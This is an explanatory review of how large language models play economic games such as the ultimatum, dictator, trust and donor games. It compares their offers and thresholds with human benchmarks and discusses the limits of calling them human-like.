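# Fairness and Reputation in Language Models Playing Strategic Games: How Far They Resemble People

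## The games, the human results and what counts as resemblance

Economic games are small experiments in which people divide money or choose whether to cooperate, under simple rules. Economists and psychologists use them to measure how much people care about fairness and reputation. The method works because a player who cared only about money would have an obvious best move in each game, and real players often choose something else. In recent years researchers have put large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, into the same games and compared their results with those of people. Some want to know how a model will behave when a person or company has it bargain for them. Others hope to use models as surrogates for human participants, because simulated players are cheap and available in any number.

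Whether a model plays the way people do depends on which people it is compared with, and on which feature of their play.

### Splitting a sum

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with another, the responder. The responder accepts or rejects, and rejection leaves both with nothing. If both cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who foresaw this would offer the smallest possible amount. People do not play like that. In the first ultimatum experiment, which Werner Güth and colleagues published in 1982, proposers offered 36.7% of the sum on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 German marks out of 4.

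Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers, all from experiments with real money. The average offer was 40.4% of the sum, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Raising the sum from the smallest in the data to the largest, 17.6% of a country's yearly income per head, lowered the share offered by less than six percentage points. First-time players offered somewhat more than experienced ones.

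In the dictator game, one player splits the sum and the responder has no veto, so a player who wanted only money would give nothing. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis put the average gift at 28.35%. *The effects of exposure to images of others' suffering and vulnerability* cites this figure and notes that the distribution is skewed, with most gifts small and a few large. In that paper's own sample, though, the most common gift was exactly half, which 260 participants chose. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, a later re-analysis found Engel's results robust with one exception. Letting dictators take money as well as give it made a substantial difference, whereas Engel had reported none.

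### Trusting, contributing and helping

In the version of the trust game that *Aging and wisdom* describes, two players start with $10 each. The investor sends the trustee an amount x, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee sends back any amount y. The investor ends with 10 − x + y and the trustee with 10 + 3x − y. A trustee who wanted only money would return nothing, so the investor should send nothing.

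*Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* reports that investors sent 51.6% in the original experiment, but averaged 29% and 38% in its own two experiments. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, investors sent about 50% of their money and trustees returned about 37% of what they had available. If a trustee returns 37% of a tripled transfer, the investor gets back $1.11 for each dollar sent, so trusting barely pays. Johnson and Mislin also found that people send a different amount when their counterpart is simulated, which matters for studies in which people play against software. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, ran the game with 7,236 adults in representative samples from six rich countries. Investors sent 60% and trustees returned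 34%.

The same participants played a public goods game in groups of four. Each member received 10 units and chose how many to put into a joint project. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four. Each unit contributed therefore returns only 0.4 to the contributor, so a player who wants to maximise their own payoff contributes nothing. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 16 units instead of 10. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the free rider ends with 22 and the others with 12. In laboratory experiments, people commonly start by contributing around half of their money, and contributions fall over the rounds.

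The prisoner's dilemma reduces this conflict to two players and two choices. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who maximise their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each instead of 3. In single-round games, the share of people who cooperate varies considerably with the payoffs and the instructions, but a third to a half is not unusual. When the same two people play repeatedly, each can also base their choices on how the other behaved in earlier rounds, which is called direct reciprocity.

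In the donor game, a donor chooses whether to pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. The recipient has no way to repay, so the design rules out direct reciprocity. In a single anonymous round, the donor always maximises their own payoff by refusing. When others can see what a player did earlier, giving may raise the donor's payoff overall, because people may help those known to have helped others, which theorists call indirect reciprocity.

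### How experimenters separate motives

A proposer who offers 40% in the ultimatum game may have a fairness concern, meaning that the division matters to them beyond their own share. The offer could also be strategic generosity, made to avoid rejection. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991) formalised the strategic problem in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*. With M dollars to divide, the proposer picks the offer X that maximises u(M − X) · F(X), where u is the value the proposer places on the money kept and F(X) is the proposer's estimate of the chance that the responder accepts X. Suppose a proposer has $10 to divide and cares only about their own average earnings. If they believe that an offer of $2 has a 40% chance of acceptance and an offer of $4 has a 95% chance, they expect to earn 8 × 0.4 = $3.20 on average from offering $2 and 6 × 0.95 = $5.70 from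 offering $4. They would therefore choose the $4 offer even though they are entirely selfish.

Experimenters therefore also run the dictator game, in which one player divides the same sum but the other cannot reject the division. If people give less here than they offer in the ultimatum game, the difference was probably meant to secure acceptance. Robert Forsythe and colleagues ran both games and found that dictators kept significantly more than proposers did, though a substantial number still gave something away. The pooled averages, 40% for ultimatum offers and 28% for dictator gifts, differ in the same direction, but they come from different experiments with different people, and a gap measured within one experiment is much better evidence.

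Dictators may still give because somebody is watching. In ordinary dictator experiments the players do not know each other's identity, but the experimenter knows who gave what. Hoffman and colleagues hid this from the experimenter too. They seated fifteen people in one room and fourteen in another. One person from the larger group served as monitor and handed an unmarked envelope to everyone else in that group. Twelve envelopes held ten one-dollar bills and ten blank slips of paper, and the other two held twenty blank slips. Each person opened the envelope inside a cardboard box, took out ten pieces of paper in any mixture of bills and blanks, and left the rest for a stranger in the other room. All the returned envelopes felt equally thick, and a recipient who found only blank paper could not tell whether the sender had kept all the money or never had any.

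Across three such sessions, two-thirds of the 36 dictators gave nothing and 84% gave at most one dollar. Two gave half, and one gave nine dollars. Offers were clearly lower than in all but one of the other treatments. In that one, dictators had earned their role in a quiz and then named a price as if selling something. The difference between observed and anonymous giving is the standard measure of image concern, the tendency to choose differently because others will see the choice. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people's regard for others in these games comes mainly from expectations about how others will react.

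That conclusion is probably too strong. Koch and Normann (2006) compared a double-blind dictator game with a version in which the recipients did not know that an experiment was taking place, and dictators gave as much in the second version as in the first. A minority of people seem to give even when nobody could judge them for keeping the money.

The trust game measures a good deal of generosity as well as trust, and a similar subtraction can separate the two. An investor may send money in the hope of a return or out of generosity, so James Cox compared the game with a dictator game in which the experimenter triples the gift and the recipient cannot return any of it. Participants sent about 60% in the trust game and 36% in the tripled dictator game. The 24-point difference reflects the expected return. Cox used a second comparison to isolate reciprocity among trustees. A 2026 replication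 of the design reproduced one of the two main findings but not the other, according to FORRT's *How to identify trust and reciprocity*. In a correlational analysis, Kovacs and colleagues found that a person's giving in the dictator game predicted the amount sent in the trust game better than the person's expected return did.

### Reputation in the laboratory

The simplest way to track reputation is image scoring. A player's score rises when they help someone and falls when they refuse, and a player who follows the strategy helps only those whose score is high enough (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001, *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*). The score does not depend on whom a player refused. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) describes more elaborate norms that take this into account.

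Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, tested this theory in an experiment with 79 people. Players took turns as donor and recipient, and nobody met the same partner with the roles reversed. Donors could see the recipient's earlier choices. On average, the recipients they helped had more generous records than those they refused.

Twenty years later Russell, Stoilova and Dosoftei (2020), in *Cooperation through image scoring*, repeated the experiment with six groups of ten and got the same central result. Recipients who got money had scores 0.92 points above their group's average for that round, and recipients who got nothing had scores 0.46 points below it. The analysis leaves out eight players who always gave and three who never did. With a second statistical method, the effect was significant only when those eleven were left out. So the average donor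 is sensitive to reputation, but a fair number of people ignore it entirely.

Donors who favour generous recipients show reputation sensitivity, meaning that they respond to a partner's known record, but they may also give to improve their own score. An experimenter can separate these motives by hiding some donors' choices from future partners. If those donors still favour recipients with good records, they cannot be doing so to improve their own score.

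### Putting a number on unfairness

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 a formula that many later researchers, including some who study language models, use to summarise fairness concern:

U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0)

Here U is how much a player values an outcome, x is the player's own payoff and y is the other player's. The expression max(y − x, 0) is the larger of y − x and zero, so the term with a, the weight on being behind, counts only when the other player has more. The term with b, the weight on being ahead, counts only when the player has more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind bothers people at least as much as being ahead, so b is no larger than a. With both weights at zero, the formula describes a player who cares only about their own payoff.

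The formula yields the lowest share that a responder in the ultimatum game will accept. Let the sum be 1 and the offer s, with s below one half. If the responder accepts, x = s and y = 1 − s, so the other player is ahead by 1 − 2s and the responder's utility is

U = s − a(1 − 2s).

Rejection gives both players zero, and U = 0. The responder accepts when s − a(1 − 2s) ≥ 0. Collecting the terms in s gives s(1 + 2a) ≥ a, and therefore

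s ≥ a / (1 + 2a).

A responder with a = 0.5 accepts no share smaller than 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, or $2.50 out of $10. This responder rejects an offer of 20%, which is worth 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1, and accepts 30%, which is worth 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. When a = 0, the threshold is zero. As a increases, the threshold approaches one half but never reaches it, so in this theory nobody rejects an equal split.

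The theory predicts dictators' choices less well. Giving away one dollar costs the dictator a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so it is worthwhile only if b is greater than one half. Below that value a dictator gives nothing, and above it exactly half, so the theory can't account for a person who gives 30%. *Direct Tests* describes a harder case for the theory, in which dictator and recipient begin with $10 each and every dollar the dictator gives up adds three to the recipient's payoff. Giving then costs money and also puts the dictator behind, so the formula predicts no gifts whatever a and b are. Anyone who gives in that game must want something other than equality, perhaps a larger total. The formula also has no term for the other player's intentions or for an audience. An estimate of a is a summary of which offers a player refuses and shouldn't be read as a measure of resentment.

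### Which people?

The 40% average for the ultimatum game comes from a narrow range of people. Of the 75 results that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, 28 came from the United States, and 64% of the 75 came from groups made up mostly of economics or business students.

Average offers differ outside that group. Joseph Henrich found that Machiguenga men in the Peruvian Amazon, dividing $160, offered 26% on average, while another team recorded 51% among a small group of participants in Japan. Henrich and colleagues then ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers and reported in 2001 that average offers ranged from 26% to 58%.

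Oosterbeek and colleagues are wary of crediting such differences to culture, because most cross-country studies sample a single city in each country. One study found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the opposite. In their own pooled data, how readily responders rejected offers varied by region, but the size of offers did not. An offer of 27% is low for American students and typical for the Machiguenga, so calling a model "human-like" means little without specifying the human benchmark, the particular set of human data used for comparison.

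### How a model plays

A language model continues the text it is given, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To have it play a game, a researcher describes the game in text and treats the model's reply as its move.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, used the usual setup. A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, required the model to answer in a fixed format with a reason, an amount to keep and an amount to give. The game text then stated, in a few sentences, the sum, who the other player was, and what would happen if that player declined. Araujo and Uhlig put each version of the question to each model 50 times, clearing the model's context between repetitions so that no answer could depend on an earlier one, and discarded replies whose amounts did not add up. Their prompt is a baseline prompt because it contains only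 the game. Other researchers add a persona prompt, which tells the model to act as a person with stated traits.

Repeating the question yields different answers because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose that at T = 1 the model gives "5" a probability of 80% and "4" a probability of 20%. At T = 0.5 the split becomes about 94 to 6, and at T = 2 it becomes about 67 to 33. A researcher can therefore widen or narrow the spread of a model's offers by adjusting the temperature, without changing anything the model has learned.

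Fifty replies from one model are therefore closer to one person answering the same question fifty times, and forgetting each answer, than to fifty people answering it once. The replies often hardly vary. Araujo and Uhlig started with 100 repetitions and halved the number because the answers were so similar.

The kind of model also matters. An instruction-tuned model, trained to follow requests, answers almost immediately. A reasoning model first writes out a long chain of reasoning, in which it may work through what the responder is likely to accept. Araujo and Uhlig allowed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, 2,000 tokens per reply and gave the others 200. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 at their default temperatures and asked for only the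 number. They tested every combination of two games, two levels of starting wealth and five stakes 150 times on each model, for a total of 3,000 answers per model. Using both games let them compare a model's offers as proposer and as dictator, as earlier studies did with people. A model that offers more as proposer is at least behaving as if rejection mattered.

### Four levels of resemblance

When a model's results are close to the human benchmark, the match could hold at any of four levels. The model's average choice may equal the human average. Its choices may also have the same spread as choices across people. It may share the human decision rule, which is how a player's choice depends on what the player has observed. Finally, the process that produces the choice may be the same.

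Simulated players can match people at one level and differ from them at the next, as an invented example shows. Ten people play the donor game. Each meets five recipients with good records and five with bad ones, and gives to all those with good records and none of the others. Three groups of ten simulated players face the same recipients.

| Group | Average rate of giving | Gifts per player | Who receives |
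|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 5 each | Recipients with good records |
| All-or-nothing players | 50% | 10 for half the players, 0 for the others | Everyone, or no one |
| Coin-like players | 50% | 5 each | Good and bad records about equally |
| Discriminating players | 50% | 5 each | Recipients with good records |

The all-or-nothing players match only the human average. The coin-like players also match the spread, so a researcher who counted only gifts per player would conclude that they behave like people. But they ignore reputation, which is what the experiment is about. In a population of such players, a good reputation would bring no benefit, and anyone who used them to predict the effect of hiding users' ratings on a website would predict no change. Only the discriminating players share the human rule of basing gifts on reputation.

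Real data also show models matching people at one level but not another. Polachek and colleagues compared their models with 916 villagers in northeast India who had played the ultimatum game for sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The villagers tended to offer a smaller share as the sum grew. Average offers by GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.1 were close to the villagers', but they varied erratically as the stakes rose. The share Gemini 1.5 Pro offered fell steadily with the stakes, as the villagers' did, but it was far too low throughout. A model can therefore get the direction of a human response right and the average wrong, so passing the test at a later level does not guarantee passing at the earlier ones.

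Spread is hard to compare between models and people, partly because published human results often omit it. Oosterbeek and colleagues had to leave the variation of offers within each experiment out of their analysis because most papers reported only averages. Comparing spreads requires the original individual choices.

The choices of the discriminating players in the example don't show what process produced them. A person may refuse to help a recipient with a bad record out of disapproval, or because they believe others expect it. A model might give the same answers because its training text contained descriptions of image-scoring experiments and their results. Choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations as long as the game looks like the published one, but changing the game may help. One could replace the score with a plain account of what the recipient did and to whom, or make helping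 a person with a bad record the choice that benefits everyone, and see whether the model's choices still change as people's do. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from the computations inside the model that precede its answer.

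## Splitting money in one-shot games

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the following year, was the first large comparison of chatbots with people in these games. The human data came from 88,595 people, mostly college and high-school students, who had played on MobLab, a platform for classroom economics experiments. The researchers gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the same instructions and had them play each role 30 times. Since nobody can pay a chatbot, they asked each model how it would play.

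Mei and colleagues adapted Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person, by replacing the interrogator with a calculation. They drew one choice at random from a model's replies and one from the human data, and checked which was more common among people. Across eight roles in six games, GPT-4's choice was more common in 45.2% of draws and less common in 31.3%, with ties in the rest. When they compared two random humans in the same way, each person's choice was more common in 39.5% of draws. GPT-4 therefore passed, while GPT-3.5 Turbo failed, with its choice more common in 30.0% of draws and less common in 45.3%.

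A player can beat real people at this test by always making the most common choice. Suppose 40% of people offer half the money, 30% offer two-fifths, 20% offer three-tenths and 10% offer one-tenth. A model that always offers half wins 60% of its comparisons and ties the rest, while a random person wins 35%, ties 30% and loses 35%. Mei and colleagues point out in a footnote that a judge who knew how the model usually plays would pick it out easily. Passing the test shows that GPT-4's choices were common among people, but not whether they were distributed as people's choices are.

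GPT-4 gave away exactly half every time, whether the other player could refuse the offer (as proposer) or not (as dictator). GPT-3.5 Turbo, like people, offered more when the other player could refuse. Both models gave more than the median student, and neither ever kept everything as dictator, although many students did.

GPT-4 was much less demanding as the recipient. Asked for the smallest part of $100 it would accept, it most often named $1, an amount that fewer than a fifth of the students would take. Its second most common answer was $50. Willingness to accept $1 is hard to reconcile with an egalitarian motive for always giving half.

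Mei and colleagues also looked for the goal that best predicted the choices. They assumed that a player maximises

w × (own payoff) + (1 − w) × (partner's payoff),

and the best-fitting weight w was 0.5 for both models and 0.6 for the students. At 0.5 a player cares only about the total. That can't explain an even split in the dictator game, where the total is the same however the dictator divides it. A second formula, which they also fitted, takes square roots first:

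(w × √own + (1 − w) × √partner)².

With w = 0.5 and $100 to divide, an even split scores (√50)² = 50, while keeping everything scores only (0.5 × 10)² = 25. For the ultimatum game alone, the simpler formula fitted best with w = 1, which means pure selfishness. Because many students demanded about half, offering half was a sensible way to make money, so the offer is consistent with either selfishness or fairness.

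Later work on the dictator game did little to settle the matter. *Uncovering the Fairness of AI* (Dodivers and Rafaï, 2025) found that altruism explained GPT-4o's choices better than a dislike of inequality. Xie et al. (2024) repeated the games with models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral and found that each had its own recognisable pattern of play, so results for GPT-4 do not describe language models in general.

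### Six models in sixteen situations

Araujo and Uhlig varied the circumstances of the ultimatum game much more than Mei and colleagues had. They tested sixteen situations, combining four sums ($10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000) with whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a person or another AI. In a second set of questions, the model took the responder's side and named the lowest share worth accepting.

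| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Llama 3.3 70B's average offer of 44.1% is the closest to the 40% average in pooled human experiments, but the model hardly ever proposed a share near 44%. Its average combines much higher and much lower offers. With $10 at stake and another AI as responder, it gave away about 92% when playing for itself and recommended giving about 20% when advising a person.

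Araujo and Uhlig read the switch as a response to whose money is at stake, but the wording of their prompts could also explain it. The advising version opens with a request for help with "an economic problem", a phrase missing from the version in which the model plays for itself. That phrase may prompt a model trained on many economics textbooks to give the textbook answer, which is to offer very little. Four of the six models recommended less than they offered when playing for themselves, and the experiment doesn't show whether the beneficiary or the phrase made the difference.

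Offers also depended on whether the responder was a person or another AI, but the models differed in which they offered more. DeepSeek's model offered people about 27 percentage points more than it offered other AIs. GPT-5 mini, Mistral and the smaller Llama also offered people more, by 7 to 13 points, while Gemma offered people 24 points less. If the models had all learned from their training text that people turn down low offers, Gemma would not have done the opposite of the rest.

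Four models offered a smaller share as the sum grew. The smaller Llama's offers fell by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase, or some 40 points between $10 and $10,000. In the pooled human experiments, offers fell by less than six points over the whole range of stakes. The share GPT-5 mini offered did not depend on the sum, and the share Gemma offered rose with it.

Most of the models gave nearly the same answer whenever they faced the same situation, so the sum being split and the identity of the players account for between 84% and 94% of the variation in offers for four of the six. GPT-5 mini and Mistral were less regular. Among people, most of the variation comes from different people making different offers in the same game. Pooling a model's answers across situations could therefore produce a spread that looks human but comes from differences between the situations.

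The offers above one half, which Araujo and Uhlig call the altruistic mode, are the strangest. Fehr and Schmidt's inequality formula can't explain them, because they leave the giver with less than the responder. Fear of rejection doesn't explain them well either, because in Fehr and Schmidt's theory nobody rejects an equal split, so offering more doesn't make acceptance more likely. Even so, in the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig attribute the generous offers to the risk of rejection, which the models often mention among their reasons. If that is the motive, the models greatly overestimate how much a responder demands.

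They also suspected that training is responsible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. This may make a model too polite to bargain. But GPT-5 mini is also a polite assistant, and it made the lowest offers of all.

For responders, Fehr and Schmidt's threshold formula can be rearranged as a = s / (1 − 2s), where s is the lowest share a responder will accept and a is how strongly it dislikes getting less than the other player. DeepSeek's threshold of 16.5% gives an a of about 0.25, which is a mild dislike. Mistral's 46.7% gives about 7, and GPT-5 mini's 0.2% gives practically zero. The calculation would be misleading for the smaller Llama because its 36.3% is also an average of extremes. It usually insisted on at least half, but would accept almost anything when playing for itself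 against another AI.

### What the offers would earn

GPT-5 mini comes closest to the textbook prediction for players who care only about money. It would have played badly against people, even though economists often call that prediction "rational".

If a proposer has $10 to split and the responder rejects anything under 25%, the proposer can earn at most $7.50, by offering $2.50. The responder would reject GPT-5 mini's average offer of 7.5%, or 75 cents, leaving the proposer with nothing. An even split would earn the proposer $5. Real responders differ in what they will accept. The 7.5% offer leaves the proposer with 92.5% of the money if accepted, so it earns more than an even split on average only if more than 54% of responders accept it (0.5 / 0.925 = 0.54).

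Araujo and Uhlig applied this calculation to all their data. They assumed that a human responder has a threshold of 25%, and that an AI responder has the threshold the same model had named in that situation. They computed the forgone payoff, which is the share of the highest possible earnings that the proposer fails to get. In the example, a proposer forgoes 100% by offering 75 cents and 33% by splitting evenly. The next table gives their results for games against a person, with a dash where they have no estimate.

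| Model | Forgone when playing for itself | Forgone when advising a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 60% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | – | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | – |

The losses have opposite causes. Gemma advised people to offer other people almost nothing, and the recipients would have rejected every offer. They would have accepted all of the smaller Llama's offers, but those offers would have given away most of the money. A human proposer who offered the usual 40% would give up 20% by the same measure, so some of what Araujo and Uhlig describe as leaving money on the table is ordinary human behaviour. Only DeepSeek's advice, close to an even split, comes near that behaviour.

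Against other AIs, the measure also shows that a model's offers and thresholds can be inconsistent. When DeepSeek's model advised a person how to deal with an AI, it recommended offering about 10%. When it was itself the AI facing a human proposer, its minimum was roughly 13% to 27%, depending on the sum, so it would have rejected every offer it recommended. GPT-5 mini forgoes 96% in the same situation, but the measure overstates the mismatch there. The model's recommended offers and its minimum were both around 1% or lower, so a gap of a few cents counts as a total loss.

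A human proposer who offers more to avoid rejection has some expectation of what the responder will accept, but these models show little sign of a consistent one.

### With and without a veto

Araujo and Uhlig did not run a dictator game, so they could not separate a wish to be fair from a wish to have the offer accepted. Polachek and colleagues could, because their ten models played both the ultimatum game and the dictator game. Their human benchmark was a 2011 experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues, in which Indian villagers offered 24% of the smallest sum and 12% of the largest. The 12% figure is uncertain because only 24 people made offers for the largest sum.

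The table gives simple averages over the five stakes.

| Model | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 18.8% | 3.3% | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.4% | 22.4% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.3% | 34.1% | +11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.9% | 15.1% | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 0.0% | +3.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 36.7% | 41.0% | −4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.5% | 6.8% | −5.3 |
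| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 46.2% | −11.5 |
| GPT-4 | 22.5% | 48.8% | −26.3 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5.1% | 34.6% | −29.5 |

Two of the model names are doubtful, because the paper's list of model identifiers has a version of GPT-5 where the text has GPT-5.1, and Claude Opus 4.5 where the text has Opus 4.1.

Only the first five models offered more when the other player could refuse, as a player who is generous for strategic reasons would. The other five gave more in the dictator game, where the recipient has no say, than in the ultimatum game, where a refusal would leave the model with nothing. GPT-4, for example, gave nearly half as dictator but less than a quarter as proposer, so its ultimatum offers cannot be explained as its dictator gift plus an extra amount to avoid refusal.

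Polachek and colleagues conclude that these five models fail to grasp the strategic difference between the games. They may be right, but the instructions could also explain the reversal. The models got nearly the same text that Andersen and colleagues had written to encourage low offers, so that they could see how responders react to them. The ultimatum version explains at length that a sensible responder accepts any positive amount and that the proposer should therefore offer the minimum. The dictator version also recommends the minimum, but in fewer words. A model that tends to follow instructions might offer less in the ultimatum game because the advice there is longer and better argued. Testing both games with neutral instructions would show whether the reversal is real.

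The five models that passed are also very different from one another. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, gave essentially nothing as dictator, so everything it offered as proposer was strategic. It usually offered a single rupee, after reasoning about how little the responder would accept. GPT-5.1's offers in the two games differed by 11 points on average, close to the 12 points between the pooled human averages. But the likeness disappears at individual stakes, where the difference was 4 points for 20 rupees, 30 points for 2,000 rupees and 1 point for 200,000. On those figures GPT-5.1 would be generous with small sums, calculating with middling sums and generous again with huge ones, which is hard to reconcile with a stable concern for fairness. Andersen and colleagues ran only the ultimatum game, so it is unknown whether the villagers would have given less as dictators.

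The ranking of the models depends on which human benchmark is used. Opus 4.1 comes closest to the villagers, who offered 19% on average, while GPT-5.1 offers far more than they did. Compared with the 40% from pooled experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro's offers are about right, GPT-5.1's are slightly high and Opus 4.1's are too low.

Polachek and colleagues tried two further changes. The first was to tell the model that it already owned 493 rupees. Earlier earnings had made no significant difference to the villagers' offers, but nine of the ten models offered less when they had money already, GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 by about 15 points. The second was a sentence near the end of the prompt, "Respond as if you are human." It should have changed nothing, because every prompt already began with that instruction. Yet it raised Kimi K1.5's offers by about 30 points, Opus 4.1's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15. Sonnet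 4.5 went the other way and offered exactly 30% every time. So even an average over 1,500 answers from one model depends heavily on a sentence that a careful reader would call redundant. (Full persona prompts can do more. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, cut the rate of fair offers from 91% to 17% by assigning increasingly selfish personalities.)

### Do chatbots act as if they were human?

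By mid-2026, the products that most people use showed no sign of the earlier models' extreme generosity or stinginess. Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini. All five offered between 30% and 47% on average, and they offered people 4 to 25 percentage points more than they offered other AIs. The minimum share they would accept as responders was 11 to 26 points higher when they acted for a person, and it fell as the sum grew.

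Gu draws the bold conclusion that repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback have led models to behave as if they were human, not just to prefer the outcomes that people prefer. Gu calls this identity internalization.

The models' averages match human averages, but the rest of the evidence gives less support to the claim that the models behave as if they were human. Any proposer that had read that people reject low offers would offer people more than machines, whether or not it took itself to be human. The thresholds fit the claim even less well. A model that behaved as if it were human should set a human threshold when it plays for itself, just as it does for a client. Instead, all five models asked for considerably less when playing for themselves, which suggests that they distinguish between a person's interests and their own.

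Gu's comparison also doesn't show that training caused this behaviour. That would require testing the same model before and after training, and Gu compared finished products with each other. Gu's products differ from Araujo and Uhlig's models in size, age and maker, and a consumer chatbot usually works under standing instructions that the company has written. Araujo and Uhlig also attributed offers of 68% to the same kind of training. An explanation that fits both those very generous offers and Gu's ordinary ones is still weak.

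A dictator game would be a better test of Gu's idea because the recipient can't reject the offer. If a model still gave people more than it gave machines, something other than the risk of rejection would have to explain the difference.

### When refusing pays

Changing the payoff for refusing is another way to find out why a threshold exists. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this in August 2026 with twelve models small enough to run on a single home graphics card. Its one-shot results are the most recent here, though the models themselves are older. None of these studies tested a model released after June 2026.

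In the ordinary games, the models matched people poorly. Bin Tareaf counted a model as equivalent to people if its average was reliably within five points of the human benchmark. One of the twelve models, Qwen2.5-14B, met that standard for ultimatum offers, and none did for dictator gifts. Seven offered between 47% and 51% in the ultimatum game, a little more than people do.

Bin Tareaf then replaced the proposer with a fixed series of offers, because a model that plays both roles and always offers half never faces a low offer. Each responder saw nine offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100, each repeated twenty times. In one version, a responder that refused got nothing, as usual. In the other, it got 40 points, so a responder trying to get the most points should refuse 37 and accept 45. A responder that had only learned that people reject offers below about a third would keep using that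 limit.

When refusing earned 40 points, DeepSeek's R1-Distill, the only reasoning model among the twelve, refused offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Two other models raised their thresholds for accepting, but not as far as 40, and two lowered theirs. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5-7B refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game, where refusing never earns more than accepting. They turned down even half the money, so they can't have been objecting to inequality, although their rejection rates alone might suggest a strong sense of fairness.

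Qwen3-32B, the most interesting of the models, had no threshold in the ordinary game. When refusing earned 40 points, it refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. It responded to the new payoff, but its threshold was about where human responders' thresholds are usually said to be. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a remembered boundary, and it is hard to see where else the number could have come from. One reasoning model with an incomplete set of runs is too little evidence to show that reasoning fixes the problem. But the test is easy to run, and it distinguishes players that the standard ultimatum game would group together.

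## Paying to punish unfair behaviour

A responder who rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game may care about fairness, or may just dislike getting less than the proposer. Third-party punishment removes most of the second motive. One player divides a sum with another, and an observer, whose own money is separate, can pay to reduce the divider's earnings but gets nothing in return.

Paying to punish unfair behaviour is a stricter test of fairness than making a generous offer, which may be strategic, or giving money in the dictator game, which may come from concern for one's image. If the game is anonymous and the players change every round, an observer who pays to punish doesn't have to fear a refusal and can't build a reputation. The test is still imperfect, because punishing cheats may benefit the punisher in ordinary life, where others are watching, and the habit could carry over into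 the laboratory. According to *Children’s Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice* (2026), researchers have long debated whether people punish on others' behalf out of strategic self-interest or moral commitment.

### A slope for people, a step for models

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) put 1,017 adults and four language models through the same 60 rounds as observers. In each round, Player 1 divided 30 points with Player 2, between 15:15 and 20:10. The observer had 10 points and could either accept the division or pay that round's cost, between 0 and 9 points, to wipe out everything Player 1 had earned without changing Player 2's share. Each observer saw every combination of the six divisions and ten costs once, with new players each time.

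Punishing in this game never makes the two players more equal. After a 16:14 division, punishment widens the gap from 2 points to 14. Even after a 20:10 division, the gap stays at 10. An observer who pays to punish must therefore want something other than equality, presumably to make Player 1 suffer for being unfair. Envy could also be a motive, because the observer has less than Player 1 in every round. But envy should hardly differ between an equal division and a 16:14 division, because Player 1 has 15 points after the first and 16 after the second.

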